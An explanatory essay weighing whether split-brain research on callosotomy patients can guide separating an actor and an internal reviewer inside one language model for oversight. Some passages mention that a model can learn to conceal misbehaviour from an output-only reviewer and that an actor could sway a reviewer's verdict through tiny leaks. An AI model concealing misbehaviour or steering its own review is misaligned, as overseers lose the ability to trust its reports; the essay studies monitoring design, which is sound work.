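# Split brains and separable modules: can hemispheric specialisation guide the division of roles inside one neural network?

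## Two hemispheres, one network and the question of separate roles

Split-brain patients have had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the brain's left and right hemispheres. Most of them talk and behave much as they did before the operation. Careful testing, however, shows that each hemisphere still processes the information it receives, while information that would normally cross to the other hemisphere does not arrive.

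Split-brain research interests people who work on artificial intelligence because they want a way to check what a large language model does. Such a model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a single artificial neural network. If surgery can divide one brain into two working parts, perhaps one network can contain a part that acts and another that reviews the action. How far the comparison holds depends on details of both the surgery and the software.

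### The brain and the cut

The two hemispheres look much alike, and each deals mostly with the opposite side of the body. The right hemisphere, for example, moves the left hand and receives touch from it. Both eyes send signals about whatever lies left of the point of gaze to the right hemisphere, and about whatever lies right of it to the left hemisphere. In most people, however, speech depends on the left hemisphere. Neurologists call this dependence on one side lateralisation.

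Perceptual information therefore arrives divided between the hemispheres, and the fibres of the corpus callosum reunite it (Westerhausen, 2022, *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*). The callosum has 200 million fibres or more. Three smaller commissures, the anterior, posterior and hippocampal, also connect the hemispheres and typically survive callosotomy (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*).

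Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, an operation called callosotomy, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. According to *Surgical Aspects of Corpus Callosotomy* (Uda, Kunihiro and colleagues, 2021), most discharges that travel from one hemisphere to the other pass through the callosum, and the best candidates for surgery are patients with drop attacks, seizures that can throw a person to the ground. *Long‐term follow‐up seizure outcomes after corpus callosotomy* (Wu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) pooled 49 case series covering 1,644 patients with at least a year of follow-up. Only 12.4% became free of all seizures, while the figure for drop attacks alone was 61.9%. A complete cut ended drop attacks in 71.5% of patients, compared with 57.1% for a cut of the front part only. But the complete cut carries a higher risk of disconnection syndrome, according to the 2026 review *Epileptogenesis and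 Epilepsy Treatment*. The hospital of Uda and colleagues therefore performs the complete operation on patients under 10 and the partial one on those over 15.

Bekir and colleagues diagnose disconnection syndrome on a given task when a patient performs above chance if stimulus and response belong to the same hemisphere, but at chance if the information has to cross between hemispheres. A patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, for instance, reports only "dog". The above-chance performance is needed for the diagnosis because it shows that the patient understands the task and can do it. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* recounts that the surgeons who pioneered the split-brain operation were puzzled by the lack of clear symptoms until the biologist Roger Sperry looked more closely.

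A fissure between the hemispheres shows the surgeon where one ends and the other begins. Uda and colleagues describe opening it, easing the frontal lobe aside, finding the corpus callosum between a pair of arteries and following a small natural cavity as a landmark for the cut. Each hemisphere is close to a complete brain. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that people who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery early in life can develop close-to-normal cognition with the other.

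### Inside a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and the network uses the final vector to predict the next token.

Two kinds of component work on the vector in each layer. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are, then brings over a weighted mixture of the information they carry. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It is made up of artificial neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The neurons' weights are among the network's parameters, which number in the billions in a large model. The parameters are learned in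 training and then stay fixed, while a neuron's output, called its activation, varies with the input.

Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_{ℓ−1} is the vector that arrives at layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the same vector once attention has made its addition. Follow this through the whole stack and the final vector equals the starting one plus everything that every component has added along the way. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, so it is tempting to see the residual stream as the network's corpus callosum. The likeness is poor. The callosum joins two halves that can live without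 it, whereas a cut through the whole residual stream leaves the later layers with no input at all.

To change a finished model with limited computing resources, developers can leave its parameters alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. A common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids 16 wide hold 131,072 in total, less than one per cent as many. Switching the adapter off restores the original model.

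### Finding a part by disabling it

A module is a part of a network that supports one function and that an experimenter can disable with little effect on other functions. It may consist of neurons or parameters. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a module may also consist of directions of activity, which are patterns across many neurons.

The test for a module is ablation, which means disabling the part and seeing what stops working. The crude way is to set its activations to zero. But the neurons may hardly ever be at zero in normal running, so the damage could come from the unusual value rather than the loss of the part. Experimenters can instead use an average activation, or the activation that the same neurons show on a slightly different input. Han and colleagues used the second method for their main tests. For a sum such as 86 + 15, they gave the chosen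 neurons their values for 86 + 16.

Even a clean ablation proves little by itself. Suppose disabling part A ruins arithmetic but leaves grammar intact. Part A might be an arithmetic module, or arithmetic might be so fragile that damage almost anywhere would ruin it first. Neurologists face the same problem with brain injuries and address it by looking for a double dissociation, which here would also require a part B whose loss harms grammar but spares arithmetic. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes this as the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience and applies it to artificial networks.

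However, it is easy to confuse ablation with callosotomy when comparing brains with networks. Ablation removes a part, while callosotomy cuts the connection between two parts and leaves both in place. A double dissociation shows that each function survives the loss of the part that supports the other. That is a weaker result than showing that both parts keep working when nothing passes between them.

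### Why put a reviewer inside the actor?

Oversight here means that people, or a part of the system acting for them, check what a model does and why. The actor is the part that produces the behaviour, and the reviewer examines that behaviour and reports on it. A simple arrangement is to make the reviewer a separate model that reads the actor's output. This may often be enough, but the reviewer sees only the output, and a model can learn in training to conceal misbehaviour.

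A reviewer in the same network could also read the actor's internal states, but this is useful only if it reveals something an outside reviewer could not learn. Barez and colleagues discuss this idea as the privileged access hypothesis, and their survey includes evidence for and against it. Models can sometimes detect a concept that experimenters have injected into their activations, and tools that translate a model's activations into words usually work better when developers build them from a copy of that model. But models predict their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is) no better than they predict another model's. In a separate study, AI agents predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools for reading its activations than with the transcript alone. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but not reliable. An internal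 reviewer is therefore worth trying, but we can't assume it will work.

Separability addresses another concern, that if the same parameters both act and report, training either function may alter or corrupt the other. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the reviewer in an adapter that stays off while the model answers and is switched on afterwards. The reviewer therefore cannot change the answer under review, and developers can make it as suspicious as they like without making the everyday model worse. The actor can still influence the review, however, because the reviewer uses the actor's parameters and reads its states.

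### Who has drawn the comparison

Split brains appear in writing about AI for different reasons. Some engineers have copied the anatomy. Rajagopalan, Rawlinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialisation*, built a network with two halves, one for local features and one for global features. *Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory* (2026) uses "split-brain" for a network whose left and right memory banks are not connected. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) instead starts with two complete language models and couples them through their internal activity.

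Other writers have used the symptoms of split-brain patients to describe language models. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) coined "computational split-brain syndrome" for models that explain a procedure perfectly and then fail to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, could describe how to compare decimals and still put 9.11 above 9.9. The examples come from models of that year, and no connections had been cut in any of them. Zhang argues that separate pathways cause the mismatch, but the evidence for the separation rests on flattened maps of the network's activity, which Zhang concedes may miss some of the structure. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) compares the reasoning that models write out with the interpreter, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's name for the process in the speaking hemisphere that explains behaviour even when that hemisphere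 has no information about the cause.

Rathi (2023) brought oversight into the comparison in a short blog post, *RLHF is like the left/right brain split*. The post likened a raw language model and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses people's judgements to control the model's behaviour, to the two sides of the brain. Rathi acknowledged that the analogy might be silly.

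*Single Stack LLMs are Split-Brain Patients*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further and proposes giving a language model a second reasoning core. It starts from a patient whose speaking hemisphere had no access to a picture of snow, and who made up a reason why the left hand had chosen a shovel. The post compares this to a language model that invents an answer when it lacks the facts, and attributes the problem to the "single stack", one stream of reasoning with no second stream to consult. In the proposed design, one core would deal with the user and the other would keep track of the long-term purpose, possibly in two virtual machines on one home computer. As evidence, the post cites Project Vend, an Anthropic trial in which one model ran a shop and another later managed it.

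This is an informal proposal from someone still trying to build the system, and its diagnosis is incomplete. The patient's missing information was in the other hemisphere, but a model that invents a fact may not hold the correct one anywhere, in which case no connection between parts could supply it. More important for the question of separate roles, the second core is a separate model. It has its own parameters and gets information about the first core through messages, as any outside supervisor would. Two models may well do better than one, but that wouldn't show whether a single network has, or could have, two parts that fit the roles.

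### Four conditions

The split brain would be a useful model of an actor and a reviewer in one network only if four conditions held. These conditions are meant for this comparison and are not an established standard in either field.

1. A boundary can be located or set. Nobody can disconnect two parts without knowing where one of them stops. The surgeon has a fissure to follow. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out particular axes, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system and keep the same computation. A boundary there has to come from experiment, or from training that puts it there.

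2. Each part works after the cut. Otherwise the cut has merely broken something. This is the half of the definition of disconnection syndrome that people tend to forget, success on tasks that stay within one hemisphere. In a network, the actor has to remain useful with the reviewer disabled, and the reviewer has to be able to judge once the actor no longer steers it.

3. No other route carries the same influence. A detour can undo a cut. In the brain the smaller commissures are candidates, although Bekir and colleagues note that they cannot fully make up for a lost callosum. Networks show what researchers call the hydra effect, in which other components partly compensate for an ablated one. A reviewer also needs evidence about the actor, so the cut has to block the actor's hold over the verdict and let the evidence through. Callosotomy is not selective in that way; it stops callosal traffic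 in both directions.

4. The parts match the actor and reviewer roles. A network might divide cleanly into a part for grammar and a part for arithmetic, and neither would oversee anything. The brain's own division is no closer to the purpose on its face. One hemisphere usually has the speech that a reviewer would need in order to report, but talking about behaviour and checking it are different jobs.

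## What patients can and cannot do after the corpus callosum is cut

Roger Sperry wondered what so large a bundle of fibres was for after reports that people recovered from callosotomy with hardly any visible effects. He began with experiments on cats and monkeys, which LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) describe in *A little history goes a long way*. Covering one eye of a normal animal does not keep a picture from either hemisphere, because each eye sends fibres to both. Sperry's group therefore also cut the optic chiasm, where some of those fibres cross over, so that each eye sent fibres only to the hemisphere on its own side. They taught the animal a task with one eye covered, then moved the cover to the other eye.

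Animals with only the optic chiasm cut did well with either eye. When the researchers had also cut the commissures, the animals failed with the untrained eye but could learn the task through it without trouble. The second hemisphere worked normally but lacked what the first had learned.

In the early 1960s Sperry began working with Joseph Bogen, a Los Angeles neurosurgeon who was performing the operation on people with epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga, then a graduate student in Sperry's laboratory, tested the patients. Bogen's operation left the optic chiasm intact, so each eye still sent signals to both hemispheres, and covering one eye would not limit a picture to one hemisphere. Gazzaniga had the patient stare at a point and flashed a picture to one side of it for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the patient to shift their gaze to it.

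### Crossed and uncrossed trials

In each trial, the experimenter chooses which hemisphere receives the input and which produces the answer. The input hemisphere depends on the side on which the picture or object appears, and the answering hemisphere depends on whether the patient responds with speech, the left hand or the right hand. A trial is uncrossed if the same hemisphere handles both input and answer, and crossed otherwise.

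Suppose a patient holds a spoon in the left hand, out of sight. Asking the patient to name it is a crossed trial, because the touch arrives in the right hemisphere and the name has to come from the left. Asking the patient to find another spoon by feel with the same hand is an uncrossed trial. A patient who fails both may have a numb hand or may not have understood. But if a patient can't name the spoon in the left hand, yet can find the second spoon and can name a spoon held in the right hand, the fault must lie between the hemispheres, because the patient can feel, name and follow instructions.

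In one early result described in *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but he could not say why. Another patient, PS, could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. According to LeDoux and colleagues, he answered questions shown on his left by picking out Scrabble letters with his left hand. He spelled "Paul" when asked "Who are you?" and "race car driver" when asked what job he wanted, although he had said "draftsman" aloud.

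All of this assumes that each answer comes from one hemisphere. That is usually safe to assume for spoken answers but less so for answers given with the arms, and much of the later argument is about what happens when the assumption fails.

### Three patients at the bedside

The most recent test of the classic account is the December 2025 study by Bekir and colleagues. Three of their patients had a completely cut callosum: NR (aged 18, six months after surgery), TJ (aged 52, nearly three years after) and LJ (aged 60, just over two years after). All three were right-handed, and tests before surgery had located their speech in the left hemisphere. A fourth patient, BT, who kept a small part of his callosum, showed no disconnection.

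None of the five tasks needs a laboratory:

- **Counting fingers.** The patient stares at the experimenter's nose and says how many fingers the experimenter is holding up to one side.
- **Locating a touch.** The experimenter touches a finger of the blindfolded patient, who indicates the spot with the same hand or, on crossed trials, the matching spot with the other hand.
- **Naming objects by feel.** The blindfolded patient names things such as scissors or a fork, holding them in one hand at a time.
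- **Copying block patterns.** The patient arranges red and white blocks to match a picture. The right hemisphere usually does this better, so left-hand trials count as uncrossed.
- **Gestures to command.** With eyes closed, the patient makes a fist, a thumbs-up and so on when told to. Language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, so left-hand trials count as crossed.

Someone guessing a number of fingers from one to five would be right 20% of the time. For touch, chance was 25% for NR and TJ, who chose among four fingers, and 20% for LJ, who chose among five. The researchers also set chance at 20% for naming, since they used five objects. Blocks and gestures have no obvious chance level, so the researchers compared the hands directly. In the table below, the uncrossed result comes first in each pair.

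| Task | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | not available |
| Locating a touch | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Naming objects by feel | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |
| Copying block patterns | 8/8, 8/8 | 5/6, 0/2 | not available |
| Gestures to command | 6/6, 5/6 | 3/3, 4/12 | 3/4, 0/3 |

To put patients on one scale, Bekir and colleagues propose a disconnection score:

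disconnection score = proportion correct on uncrossed trials − proportion correct on crossed trials

A score of 0 means that crossing makes no difference, and the researchers read a score near 1 as full disconnection. On the touch task, TJ scores 26/26 − 4/30, or about 0.87, and NR scores 7/8 − 3/8, or 0.50.

However, the expected score for a total disconnection is only 0.75, because a patient who gets every uncrossed trial right and guesses on the crossed ones will still get about a quarter of those right when there are four fingers to choose from. TJ scored higher because she got only 4 of 30 crossed trials right, where chance would give seven or eight, but that shortfall is small enough to be accidental. Scores from tasks with different chance levels are also not strictly comparable.

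TJ's results best support the classic account. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, and the experimenter stopped after one trial. Yet she had no trouble locating touches on that hand, as long as she used the same hand to answer. With her left hand, she made only 4 of 12 gestures on spoken command, but 9 of 9 when she could copy the experimenter. So neither numbness nor weakness can explain her failures.

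NR is harder to classify. He copied every block pattern with both hands and missed only one gesture with his left. His family said he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation, and Bekir and colleagues also suggest that both of his hemispheres may handle these skills. He named three of the five objects placed in his left hand. The probability of doing that well by guessing is 0.058, just over the conventional limit of 0.05, so the researchers treat the result as chance performance. But the calculation assumes he knew which five objects to guess from. If he did not, three correct names are hard to explain by luck.

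The definition of disconnection syndrome makes this problem worse, because under it a failure to beat chance counts as evidence that no information crossed. With few trials, a patient can easily fail to beat chance even when some information crosses. NR needed five correct answers out of eight to pass the crossed touch trials. Someone with a true success rate of 50%, twice the chance level, would fail more often than not.

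The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They had not preregistered the study, that is, published their analysis plan in advance. Fatigue and lack of time kept the trial numbers low and uneven, and the researchers cut some crossed tasks short to spare a struggling patient. None of the differences between hands on blocks or gestures reached statistical significance. The remaining evidence is a consistent gap on the touch task in all three patients, and most of it comes from TJ's thirty crossed trials.

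### Either hand, either side

Eight years earlier, two other patients had given very different results. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) set out to measure how strongly patients' responses depended on where things appeared. On the classic textbook account, the left hand should respond well to things on the left and badly to things on the right, while the right hand and speech should show the reverse. Earlier researchers had reported this pattern, but according to Oxford University Press' *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017), nobody had quantified its strength. A large effect would be compatible with some communication between the hemispheres, whereas an absolute one would suggest two separate agents.

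Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes five experiments on two patients as variations on one theme. A dot, shape or picture appeared on one side of a screen, and the patient had to locate or identify it by speaking or by pointing with the left or right hand. An eye-tracker checked where the patient was looking. Both patients also had to compare items on opposite sides of the screen.

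The patients tested by Pinto and colleagues could not compare items across the two sides of the visual field, as the classic account predicts. But they recognised the presence, location, orientation and identity of single items on either side well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. The type of response made no difference, even on the trials where they felt most confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides visual perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

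Performance still depended on which side of the screen the pictures appeared. In one case that de Haan and colleagues describe, a patient matched pictures to a sample better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words far better when they appeared on the right. Each hemisphere seems to have done the task it was better at. Surprisingly, the left-side advantage for matching pictures persisted even when the patient answered aloud or with the right hand. The right hemisphere's work was somehow reaching speech and the right hand, which the surgery should have cut off from it.

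### How an answer could get across

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied in the same year that one hemisphere might be cueing the other through the body. For example, if a dot appears on the left, the right hemisphere receives it, and a muscle near the eye may tighten, perhaps too slightly for anyone watching to notice. Because both hemispheres share one face, the left hemisphere can sense the movement and direct an answer without any nerve fibre carrying the picture between them.

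*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment from 1971. Two patients, LB and CC, could name which of two numbers had appeared on their left, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than when it appeared on their right. LB could also name any digit from 2 to 9 on his left, but took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Nobody established whether the signal that stopped his count travelled through his muscles or through lower parts of his brain.

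Joe once did something similar visibly. An experimenter flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up for "higher" or down for "lower", until he got it right. This looks like two agents playing a guessing game, but De Haan and colleagues point out that it could also be one agent who knows the answer and has trouble putting it into words.

Volz and colleagues offer another explanation for answers given by hand, which is that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, at least for simple pointing. They cite patient JW, who saw "arrow" on one side and "bow" on the other and drew a bow and arrow with his left hand, as though the ideas had merged. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", he used the same hand to draw a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. The two hemispheres had evidently used the hand in turn. Volz and colleagues accept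 that same-side control cannot explain how patients speak correctly about things on the left.

The cueing account fits the 2017 results less well on one point than Volz and colleagues suggest. They predicted that information about an object's location would cross between the hemispheres but information about its identity would not, because a twitch can easily indicate a place, while identity is much harder to encode. They wrote that Pinto's group had found exactly this, but the summary of the group's 2017 paper reports recognition of identity well above chance for every kind of answer.

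Researchers also disagree about what the patients' response times show. When the patients indicated locations by hand, the crossed answers were not significantly slower than the uncrossed ones, which Pinto's group took as evidence against cueing. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had many years to practise, and that the 2017 paper gave no reaction times for the spoken answers, where a delay would be most informative.

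Pinto's side also objects that patients have no reason to develop elaborate cues, because they move their heads and eyes in daily life, so both hemispheres get the information anyway. Another objection is that cueing probably carries no more than one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because LB managed to choose among eight digits, which takes three bits. If he got one bit at each step of his count (not yet, not yet, now), then a very narrow channel was enough, given time and a short list of possible answers.

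The hypothesis is hard to refute as long as nobody measures the cues, because almost any success on a crossed trial can be attributed to them. Volz and colleagues suggest recording eye movements, muscle activity and brain activity throughout the task, which would be a fair test.

### Common ground, and a patient who felt sure

In 2020 members of both camps, including Pinto, Volz and Steven Hillyard, wrote a review together, *Split-Brain* (de Haan and colleagues), which shows that they disagree about less than their earlier exchange suggests. They agree that most patients cannot compare the shapes or identities of objects across the midline, but that patients can detect something anywhere in view and indicate where it is, with either hand or in words. When patients in the early studies said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify what was there.

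Some other kinds of visual information cross between the hemispheres. Patients can tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides of the visual field would meet if extended. When two dots flash one after the other, one on each side, patients can tell whether the pair looks like a single moving dot. In another experiment, patients could identify letters on either side, responding with either hand, but mostly could not tell whether two letters on opposite sides were the same. Two items can therefore each reach the same output even when the patient cannot compare them.

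The reviewers could not settle how information still passes between the hemispheres. They list cueing, same-side control of the arms, and the many connections below the cortex that surgeons leave in place. These include the connections of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends it to both. These explanations are compatible, and their importance may change with time. Shortly after surgery, a patient's hand may seem to act by itself, and the patient may only later learn to use the remaining routes.

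In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues went back to DDC, one of the patients from 2017. Surgeons had removed his whole callosum and most of his anterior commissure. In the first experiment, two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, on the same side or on opposite sides, and DDC said whether they matched and how sure he was. He did better than chance only when the shapes were on the same side. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21% of the same-side trials, and he remarked that the opposite-side trials were easier.

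The second experiment broke the task into steps. A square or circle appeared on one side. After a pause, a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. DDC was to answer "X" if he saw an X and name the first shape if he saw a question mark. He could answer an X without remembering the shape, so the question-mark trials matter most. On these he was right 68.7% of the time when the two items were on opposite sides, and 58.7% when they were on the same side.

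Pinto and colleagues propose two routes for combining information from the two halves of the visual scene. The fast, automatic route runs through the callosum, and DDC had lost it. A slower, more deliberate route still worked, and it may carry something like the idea "circle" rather than a picture of one. They suggest DDC did not use it in the first experiment because he did not realise that the automatic route had failed.

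The result is interesting but does not rule out cueing. On every opposite-side trial, the speaking hemisphere needed only one bit of information, which is the amount Pinto's group allows for cueing. It had either seen the question mark and needed to know "square or circle", or seen the shape and needed to know "question mark or X". Pinto's group replies that DDC would have noticed such a strategy and that their patients have never mentioned one, but LB did mention one. Their argument that the pause alone cannot explain the success is stronger, because an earlier patient with a partial cut failed a matching task that also had a delay.

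The numbers are also modest. A patient who had forgotten the shape would guess right half the time, and there were at most 48 question-mark trials of each type. A rate of 68.7% is probably better than guessing, but it is too low to call "almost perfect recollection", as the study does.

### No sign of motor unity in 2025

In 2017, Pinto's group found that patients could respond to either side with either hand, an ability called "motor unity". Bekir and colleagues reported no behavioural evidence of it in their three patients with complete callosotomy, and suggest that cueing may explain the 2017 results.

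The 2025 results conflict with those from 2017. TJ could not say how many fingers were shown on her left, while Pinto's patients could identify pictures there. The 2025 touch results also conflict with a study that Pinto and colleagues cite, in which split-brain patients detected and located touches whichever way they responded. But the 2025 study did not repeat the 2017 experiments. Its only test with fingers on one side required a spoken answer, and the researchers note that they should have added left-hand answers. They had no eye-tracker, and the visual results come from a handful of trials.

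The patients also differed. Bekir's had been operated on between six months and three years earlier, whereas Discover reports that both of Pinto's had surgery decades earlier and that his group accepted that connections might have re-formed. Both sets of results would fit if the hemispheres are almost fully disconnected at first and exchange more information as the years pass. This is a guess, because nobody has followed the same patients over that whole period with the same tests. Gazzaniga, Volz and Michael Miller, who had argued against Pinto's conclusion, co-wrote the 2025 study, so each side has mostly confirmed its own view on its own patients.

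### One conscious subject or two?

Most of these researchers care about the experiments because they might reveal something about consciousness. They want to know whether all the experiences in a split brain belong to one subject or whether each hemisphere has its own point of view.

Volz and colleagues think the right hemisphere most likely has a separate stream of consciousness. It can match pictures with words, keep them in memory and start a suitable action while the speaking hemisphere has no information about any of it. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that something so sophisticated could happen without consciousness. Their hunch is reasonable, but people process a good deal of information unconsciously, and researchers disagree about how much information processing needs awareness.

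Pinto's group can support the other view by pointing out that patients respond easily to the whole visual field, and that they feel and behave like one person. The 2017 study also used confidence as a sign of conscious perception. But DDC was later most confident about comparisons he could not make, which makes confidence a less reliable sign.

Behaviour alone may never settle whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two, because two agents who coordinate through one body could look just like one agent who receives two streams of information and cannot combine them. De Haan and colleagues therefore suggest a test that requires no outward behaviour. The patient would freely choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two choices were unrelated, that would weaken the case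 for a single mind.

Theories of consciousness disagree about how many conscious subjects there are after callosotomy. Integrated information theory ties a conscious subject to the system in which information is most strongly integrated. After the surgery there is far more integration within each hemisphere than between them, so the theory implies two subjects. Recurrent processing theory does not require integration across the whole brain and allows for one. The reviewers also consider intermediate answers, such as two subjects who share some experiences. They jointly concluded that the evidence is insufficient to settle the question, and the 2023 and 2025 studies have not changed that.

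### Two working halves in one body

Whether each half still works matters more for the comparison with a neural network than how many subjects there are. There is good evidence that each half does. The right hemispheres of Sperry's animals and of TJ could do tasks that they could not pass on to the left. Volz and colleagues cite two experiments in which the separation helped. In one, patients found a target among distracting items about twice as fast when the items were spread over both sides as when they were all on one side, while people with an intact callosum gained nothing from the spread. In the other, patients remembered two visual sequences at once, one on each side, which the comparison group could not do.

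The two hemispheres still share a body, with one face, one pair of eyes and arms that both can partly control. De Haan, Scholte and colleagues (2021), in *Singularity and consciousness*, suggest that the sense of being a single "me" comes from the need to act with a single body, and that many conscious processes may run side by side without being joined. They scanned a split-brain patient at rest and found that activity was still substantially coordinated across the hemispheres. Scans of Bekir's complete-callosotomy patients looked much less like those of healthy people, so it is unclear how general the finding is. Coordinated activity also doesn't show that specific information, such as the name of a picture, passes from one hemisphere to the other.

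The two hemispheres also shared years of experience before surgery. TJ had lived with a connected brain for 49 years before her operation, and LJ for 57. When PS spelled "Paul" with his left hand, he drew on experience that both hemispheres had shared. Callosotomy in adults therefore shows that two parts can keep working after they are separated, but not that either would have learned its job alone.

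An actor and a reviewer inside one network would likewise share their training, the text they read and perhaps their parameters. This matters when testing whether they are separate, because a reviewer's verdict can be a single bit ("approve" or "reject"), about as much information as LB needed at each step of his count. Experimenters who cut the main connection between the two would have to check for leaks that small before concluding that the actor no longer decides the verdict.

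## How much of the connection has to be cut

BT had his callosotomy at 22. The surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped about a centimetre short because a nearby artery was becoming congested, according to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*. This left part of the splenium, the rearmost section, intact. Bekir and colleagues, who tested BT alongside three patients with complete cuts, expected the remnant to help him only with vision.

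*Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* (Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, 2000) sets out the standard map of the callosum. Signals for movement cross near the front of the callosum's middle section, touch further back, hearing further back still, and vision in the splenium. If this map is right, a patient with only a splenium should be able to say what he sees on his left, but not name a fork he feels with his left hand.

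BT counted fingers correctly on all four trials on each side. He located all ten touches with the hand the experimenter had touched, and all ten with the other hand. He copied every block pattern and made every gesture with either hand, and he named four of the five objects in his left hand. When the experimenter held up fingers on both sides at once, BT correctly said whether the numbers matched on nine of ten trials, while NR, who had no callosum left, was correct on four. BT's first assessment came 70 months after surgery, and a full set of tests about 17 months later gave the same results.

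Tests this short can't show that information crosses perfectly. Someone with a true success rate of 75% on crossed touches would score ten out of ten about one time in 18. Bekir and colleagues accept that their tasks may have missed whatever the front of the callosum does. But the map predicted that performance on touch would be at chance, and someone guessing among five fingers would almost never get a perfect score.

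Brain scans showed a similar pattern. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, in people at rest. They scanned four patients with complete cuts, one with about 62% of the callosum intact, and BT, with about 10% intact. They compared these patients with 100 healthy adults (Petrova, 2025, *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*). After a complete cut, networks that normally span both hemispheres were largely confined to one side. In both patients with partial cuts, connectivity between the hemispheres looked almost normal, even among regions whose own callosal fibres the surgeon had cut.

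However, shared input can produce the same kind of correlation. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, showed films to eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, and found that connectivity between the hemispheres increased across much of the brain. Both hemispheres were receiving the same film. BT's behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of communication than his scans.

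### Detours, time and a possible threshold

A touch on BT's left hand could reach his left hemisphere by a detour. The signal would travel towards the back of the right hemisphere, cross at the splenium and travel forwards in the left. Michael Miller, who led the research with BT, told Fernandez that the scans showed some "unusual routing" from the front of the brain to the back.

Such a detour may not need any new connections. *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Roland, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) reports scans of 22 patients before callosotomy and one day after it. Sixteen had complete cuts, and six had partial cuts that spared the splenium. Both operations cut the fibres between the frontal lobes, yet connectivity between those lobes fell less after the partial cut. Roland and colleagues infer that the rear regions, which the splenium still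 joined, were acting as a relay. One day is hardly enough time to grow a new pathway, so the relay presumably used existing connections.

But connectivity between the left and right areas for touch and movement fell about as much after a partial cut as after a complete one. In BT, this connectivity was normal six years after surgery. This suggests that the brain gradually learns to make better use of the surviving fibres, and earlier behavioural results fit this explanation. Funnell and colleagues describe patients, tested within six months of surgery, who kept only a third of the splenium and could transfer visual information but nothing else. Miller reported at a symposium (abstracts in Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, 2026) that a couple of patients with partial cuts, tested more than a year after surgery, had no disconnection on any task.

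Roland and colleagues rescanned three patients after two to seven years and found no recovery, but we can't infer much from these cases about an adult like BT. Two of the patients had complete cuts, so they had no callosal fibres left to make better use of. The third had a partial cut at the age of two and was sedated for the later scan.

Bekir and colleagues also suggest that recovery fails below a threshold number of surviving fibres. An earlier patient, JKN, had lasting difficulties on some crossed tasks and may have kept less of the splenium than BT. But JKN's tests probably took place within a year of surgery, so a shorter recovery time could explain the difference equally well. Nobody tested BT in his first year. Without such a test, or more patients with remnants of different sizes, there is no way to tell a sharp threshold from a gradual decline.

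The smaller commissures are unlikely to explain BT's results, because the patients with complete cuts had kept theirs too. Some of those patients have since taken a computerised version of Pinto's 2017 task with eye-tracking, and Miller reports no sign of unified control. However, Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues (2024) found activity on both sides in the basic sensory networks of six patients, five with complete cuts, 18 to 24 years after surgery (*Interhemispheric functional connectivity*). They suspect that routes below the cortex link the two sides. Shared input could also contribute, since the patients had their eyes open in the scanner.

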